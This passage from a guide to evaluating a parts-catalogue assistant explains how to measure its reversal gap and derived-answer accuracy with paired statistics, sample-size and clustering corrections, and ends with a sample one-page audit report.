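Grading is probably a smaller problem for short factual answers than for long ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice of grader accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the average score on a safety test without fixed answers. Adding questions does not reduce this part of the variance. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, most of the uncertainty in the score came from the choice of questions.

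### An example with 400 facts

Suppose the auditor asks about 400 facts in both orders, with these results:

| | Reverse right | Reverse wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 280 | 60 | 340 |
| Direct wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Direct accuracy is 85 per cent (340 out of 400) and reverse accuracy is 75 per cent (300 out of 400), so the reversal gap is 10 percentage points.

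To find out how precise this figure is, the auditor gives each fact a difference of 1 if the assistant was right only in the direct order, −1 if it was right only in reverse, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is the gap, g = 0.10. If d is the share of facts with a difference other than zero, here 80 out of 400 or 0.20, the standard error of the gap is

√((d − g²) / n) = √((0.20 − 0.01) / 400) = 0.022

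The 95 per cent interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, or 5.7 to 14.3 points. Miller calls this method a paired analysis. If the auditor had asked the direct questions about one set of 400 facts and the reverse questions about another, the interval would have been 4.5 to 15.5 points. The auditor would have needed about 660 facts in each set to match the paired precision.

The *McNemar test* checks whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 320 facts with the same result in both orders. If order made no difference, the other 80 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic is

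(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce a value of 20 or more less than once in 100,000 audits.

The test has several versions, and the choice can matter in a small audit. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.033, while the exact version gives 0.053, just short of significance. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version because it misses too many real differences. They recommend the mid-p test, which gives 0.035 here and which an auditor can calculate in Excel.

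The report should state that the assistant knew 20 per cent of the facts in only one order. Unlike the gap, this figure doesn't depend on which order the auditor called direct. It is also closer to what a customer would notice, which is that the assistant can give a fact in one order but not the other.

The average may hide differences between kinds of fact. Suppose the gap is 4 points for the 200 well-known facts and 16 points for the 200 little-known ones, which averages 10 points. If 80 per cent of customers' questions concern well-known facts, the gap for an average customer question is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4 points.

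An audit should count abstentions separately from wrong answers. Suppose the 60 failures on direct questions consist of 40 wrong answers and 20 abstentions, while the 100 failures on reverse questions consist of 44 wrong answers and 56 abstentions. The assistant then gives wrong answers to 10 per cent of direct questions and 11 per cent of reverse ones. Abstentions account for 36 of the 40 additional failures on reverse questions. A reply such as "I don't know" may annoy users, but it is much less likely than a wrong answer to make them buy the wrong filter.

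### Why not keep only the facts it knows?

Dropping the facts that the assistant got wrong in the direct order, on the grounds that it can hardly reverse a fact it doesn't know, would inflate the gap between direct and reverse accuracy from 10 to 18 points. Direct accuracy on the remaining 340 facts would be 100 per cent by construction, and reverse accuracy would be 280 out of 340, or 82 per cent. The gap would grow because this selection keeps all 60 facts that the assistant knew only in the direct order and discards all 20 that it knew only in reverse.

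Testing reversal only on facts the assistant gets right in the direct order can create a gap where there is none. Suppose the assistant answered correctly on 280 facts in both orders, 40 only in the direct order, 40 only in reverse, and 40 in neither. Its accuracy would be 80 per cent in each order. But on the 320 facts it got right in the direct order, its accuracy would be 100 per cent in that order and 87.5 per cent in reverse, an apparent gap of 12.5 points. The test of GPT-4 on celebrities' parents has this problem.

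The 82 per cent is still useful if the report correctly describes it as the chance that the assistant can give a fact in reverse when it can give it directly. Of the 300 facts the assistant can give in reverse, it can give 280, or 93 per cent, directly.

The assistant would also get some facts wrong if the auditor only reworded the direct question, so each direct question should have a second wording for comparison. If the assistant still gets 95 per cent of the 340 facts right after a rewording and 82 per cent after a reversal, about 13 of the 18 percentage points lost after the reversal come from the change in order.

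### How many facts and how many tries?

An auditor should choose the number of facts before the test, according to the smallest gap that would matter. Miller gives a general formula for comparing two sets of scores on the same questions. With one result per fact in each order, it reduces to

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the gap to detect and d is the share of facts that the assistant knows in only one order. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 per cent significance level. If d is 20 per cent, the numbers are:

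| True gap | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 150 |
| 5 points | about 620 |
| 3 points | about 1,740 |
| 2 points | about 3,900 |

An audit of 400 facts can therefore reliably detect a gap of about 6 points. It would probably miss a gap as small as the 2 points GPT-5 showed with thinking, so a report of "no significant gap" should include the confidence interval for the gap.

Asking each question more than once can partly make up for having fewer facts to test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating questions reduces only prediction noise. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking it four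 times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

When new questions cost little, adding questions is usually better than repeating them. On the multiple-choice test, Messing found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a better allocation of the same number of calls. An auditor's costs are different because two people have to verify each fact, while another try costs a few cents at most.

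### Related questions

The calculations so far treat the 400 facts as independent. Facts from the same page often aren't, because a model that has learned one of them has probably learned the others. Miller calls such groups *clusters*. For a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error.

Suppose the 400 facts came from 100 catalogue pages, four from each, and the assistant always had the same result on all four. The audit would then be only as informative as one with 100 independent facts. The gap would still be 10 points, but the interval would widen from 5.7–14.3 to 1.5–18.5. With real clusters, the interval usually falls between these two. The simplest precaution is to take one fact per page. Otherwise, the auditor should calculate the standard error using pages rather than individual facts as the unit, which free software such as the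 Python library *evalci* (2026) can do.

Repeats and rewordings of a question form clusters too. An auditor who asks about 400 facts five times each and treats the results as 2,000 facts would report a margin of error of 1.9 points instead of 4.3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by *resampling*, which estimates error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Each draw keeps a question together with all its rewordings.

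Clusters don't matter if the auditor wants to describe only the facts in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the company sells only 400 filters and the auditor tests them all, the only uncertainty left is how much the assistant's answers vary. If the auditor tests a sample from a larger catalogue, they need the wider intervals that account for clusters.

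### Do the parts explain the derived answers?

The spare-parts question has three inputs and a rule. If the assistant gets each input right 95 per cent of the time and the rule right 98 per cent of the time, and these errors are independent, it should get every part right in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.84

or 84 per cent of cases.

A derived score that matches this prediction may still be poor, because the prediction assumes that errors are independent, and they may not be. If the search can't find the page for an obscure pump, the assistant may get all three of its prices wrong. When errors fall on the same questions, fewer questions contain an error. With the same four accuracies, the share of questions with every part right could be anywhere from 83 per cent, if no two errors fall on the same question, to 95 per cent, if the errors overlap as much as possible. The product of the accuracies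 is almost at the bottom of this range, so when errors overlap, a score that matches it can be well below what should be expected.

A better check is the compositionality gap, which counts only the questions for which the assistant got every part right. Suppose the results for 300 derived questions are:

| | Derived answer right | Derived answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part right | 243 | 27 | 270 |
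| At least one part wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 252 | 48 | 300 |

The overall score is 252 out of 300, or 84 per cent, which exactly matches the predicted product. But the assistant got 27 of the 270 questions wrong even when it had every part right, a compositionality gap of 10 per cent. The nine questions it got right despite a wrong part shouldn't count as evidence that it can combine facts, because it may have used a shortcut or two errors may have cancelled out.

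Yang, Kassner and colleagues scored two-hop questions this way in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). An auditor can also look for shortcuts by removing the name from a question and asking it again.

This check works only if the assistant gets the parts right reliably. If it gets each of the four parts right on 97 per cent of tries, and the errors are independent, about 11 per cent of derived answers will have at least one part wrong. That alone could account for the 27 failures. The auditor should therefore count a part as right only if the assistant got it right on every try. Where the product shows the written steps, the auditor should also read them to see which part failed.

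An audit should score each kind of derived question separately. Of the 7,232 questions that Yang and colleagues used, 6,975 had a year as the intermediate fact, so an overall average would have hidden how much better the best models did when that fact was a country. For the pump assistant, the report should give separate scores for totals, delivery dates and questions about which parts fit together.

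### When the assistant makes no mistakes

If the assistant gets all 300 questions about maximum pressure right, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of answering all 300 correctly, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. When there are no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. With 30 questions it is about 10 per cent, which is too high to reassure someone about to connect a pump.

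The limit holds only if the grader catches every mistake. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to certify that a failure rate is below a limit when the grader is imperfect. In the simplest case, if the grader notices only 80 per cent of wrong answers and finds none in 300, the limit is about 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The limit also rises when questions are clustered. If the 300 questions cover only 50 families of pumps, and the assistant gets each family either all right or all wrong, the limit is about 6 per cent.

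Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas for error margins work badly with fewer than a few hundred questions. If the assistant gets 29 out of 30 right, the usual formula gives an impossible interval of 90 to 103 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 83 to 99 per cent.

### Matching failures to remedies

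The separate runs and the record of tool calls usually narrow a failure down to one or two causes:

| What the auditor finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both orders without tools, right with the source page in the prompt | The model never learned the fact or can't recall it | Let the assistant look it up |
| Right only in the direct order, but right both ways with thinking | Weak recall in reverse | Use more thinking, or look it up |
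| Right only in the direct order, even with thinking | The reverse fact may be missing from the weights | Look it up; if fine-tuning, use masked fine-tuning or state facts in both orders |
| The assistant searched but missed the right page | The search index lacks the words customers use | Add part numbers, other spellings and old names |
| The assistant didn't search | It relied on stored facts | Require a search for this kind of question |
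| Every part right, derived answer right only with written steps | Trouble combining facts | Make the assistant state the inputs before the result |
| Inputs right, rule question wrong | Wrong rule or arithmetic | Provide a tested calculator |
| Many wrong answers, few abstentions | Guessing | Tell the assistant when to abstain, then test both orders again |

A company that buys access to a model usually can't change how the developer trained it, so it has to rely mostly on the remedies in the table. It may therefore not need to know whether the model never stored a fact or only failed to recall it.

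After a repair, the auditor should test the assistant on facts that nobody used to find or fix the problem. A company could easily take the 120 facts that failed in at least one order and add them to the assistant's instructions. This would bring the gap on the original register close to zero without improving answers about the rest of the catalogue. The International Network calls reporting results on the same data used for adjustments one of the most common and consequential mistakes of its kind.

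### Don't search tools make this unnecessary?

Models can reverse a fact almost perfectly when it is in the prompt, so an assistant that always finds the right page and reads it correctly should have almost no reversal gap. A company whose assistant looks everything up might therefore object, with good reason, that it doesn't matter how the model stores facts.

The first run of the audit tests whether the assistant finds the facts it needs by searching. It may not search at all, as happened with Mistral Small 3.1 when searching was optional. It may also miss an entry by searching for "F-118" when the catalogue prints "F118". Derived questions are harder because no page gives the total for every basket of parts, so the assistant has to find several prices, apply the right tax and add them up. Even with a web search, GPT-6 got only 66 per cent of tax returns completely right.

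An average over all questions can hide what happens when the assistant doesn't search. Suppose it searches for 90 per cent of the facts, with a gap of 1 point, and answers the other 10 per cent from memory, with a gap of 20 points. The overall gap is only 2.9 points. The auditor should therefore report results separately for answers with and without a search.

The runs without tools are optional if the product, as customers use it, has almost no gap and nearly always combines correct inputs correctly. They are still worthwhile if the assistant sometimes has to work without search, such as during an outage or in a version that runs on a phone. Calderon and colleagues also argue that stored knowledge remains essential for fluency, speed and connecting information from different contexts.

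### A one-page report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft of voluntary guidance, notes that the readers of such reports include business decision-makers and procurement specialists. They need to see on one page what the auditor tested and how far the result applies. Here is a completed form for the pump assistant, which uses the examples above and some further invented details:

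| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Pump assistant, version of 1 December 2026, search on, medium thinking |
| Requirement, set before the test | At least 80% correct in each order |
| Facts | 400 from a catalogue of 6,000, one per page; half well known, half little known |
| Tries | 5 per question, 3 right answers needed |
| Direct and reverse accuracy | 85% and 75%; requirement not met for reverse questions |
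| Reversal gap | 10 points (95% interval 5.7 to 14.3); 6.4 points weighted by use |
| Right in one order only | 20% of facts |
| Wrong answers | 10% direct, 11% reverse |
| Abstentions | 5% direct, 14% reverse |
| Derived questions | 84% of 300 right; 90% of the 270 with every part right |
| Safety list | No errors in 300 questions on maximum pressure; error rate probably below 1% |
| Grader | People read a reply for all 160 failed questions and 200 of those passed, and corrected 3 marks |
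| Main cause | Search often misses pages when the question gives only a part number |
| Remedy | Add part numbers to the search index, then retest with 400 new facts |
| Valid for | Catalogue facts, with this version and these settings |

The auditor should keep every question, reply and mark, the exact model version and settings, and the tool calls. If the developer later updates the model, the company can ask the new version the same questions and compare the two versions' answers fact by fact.
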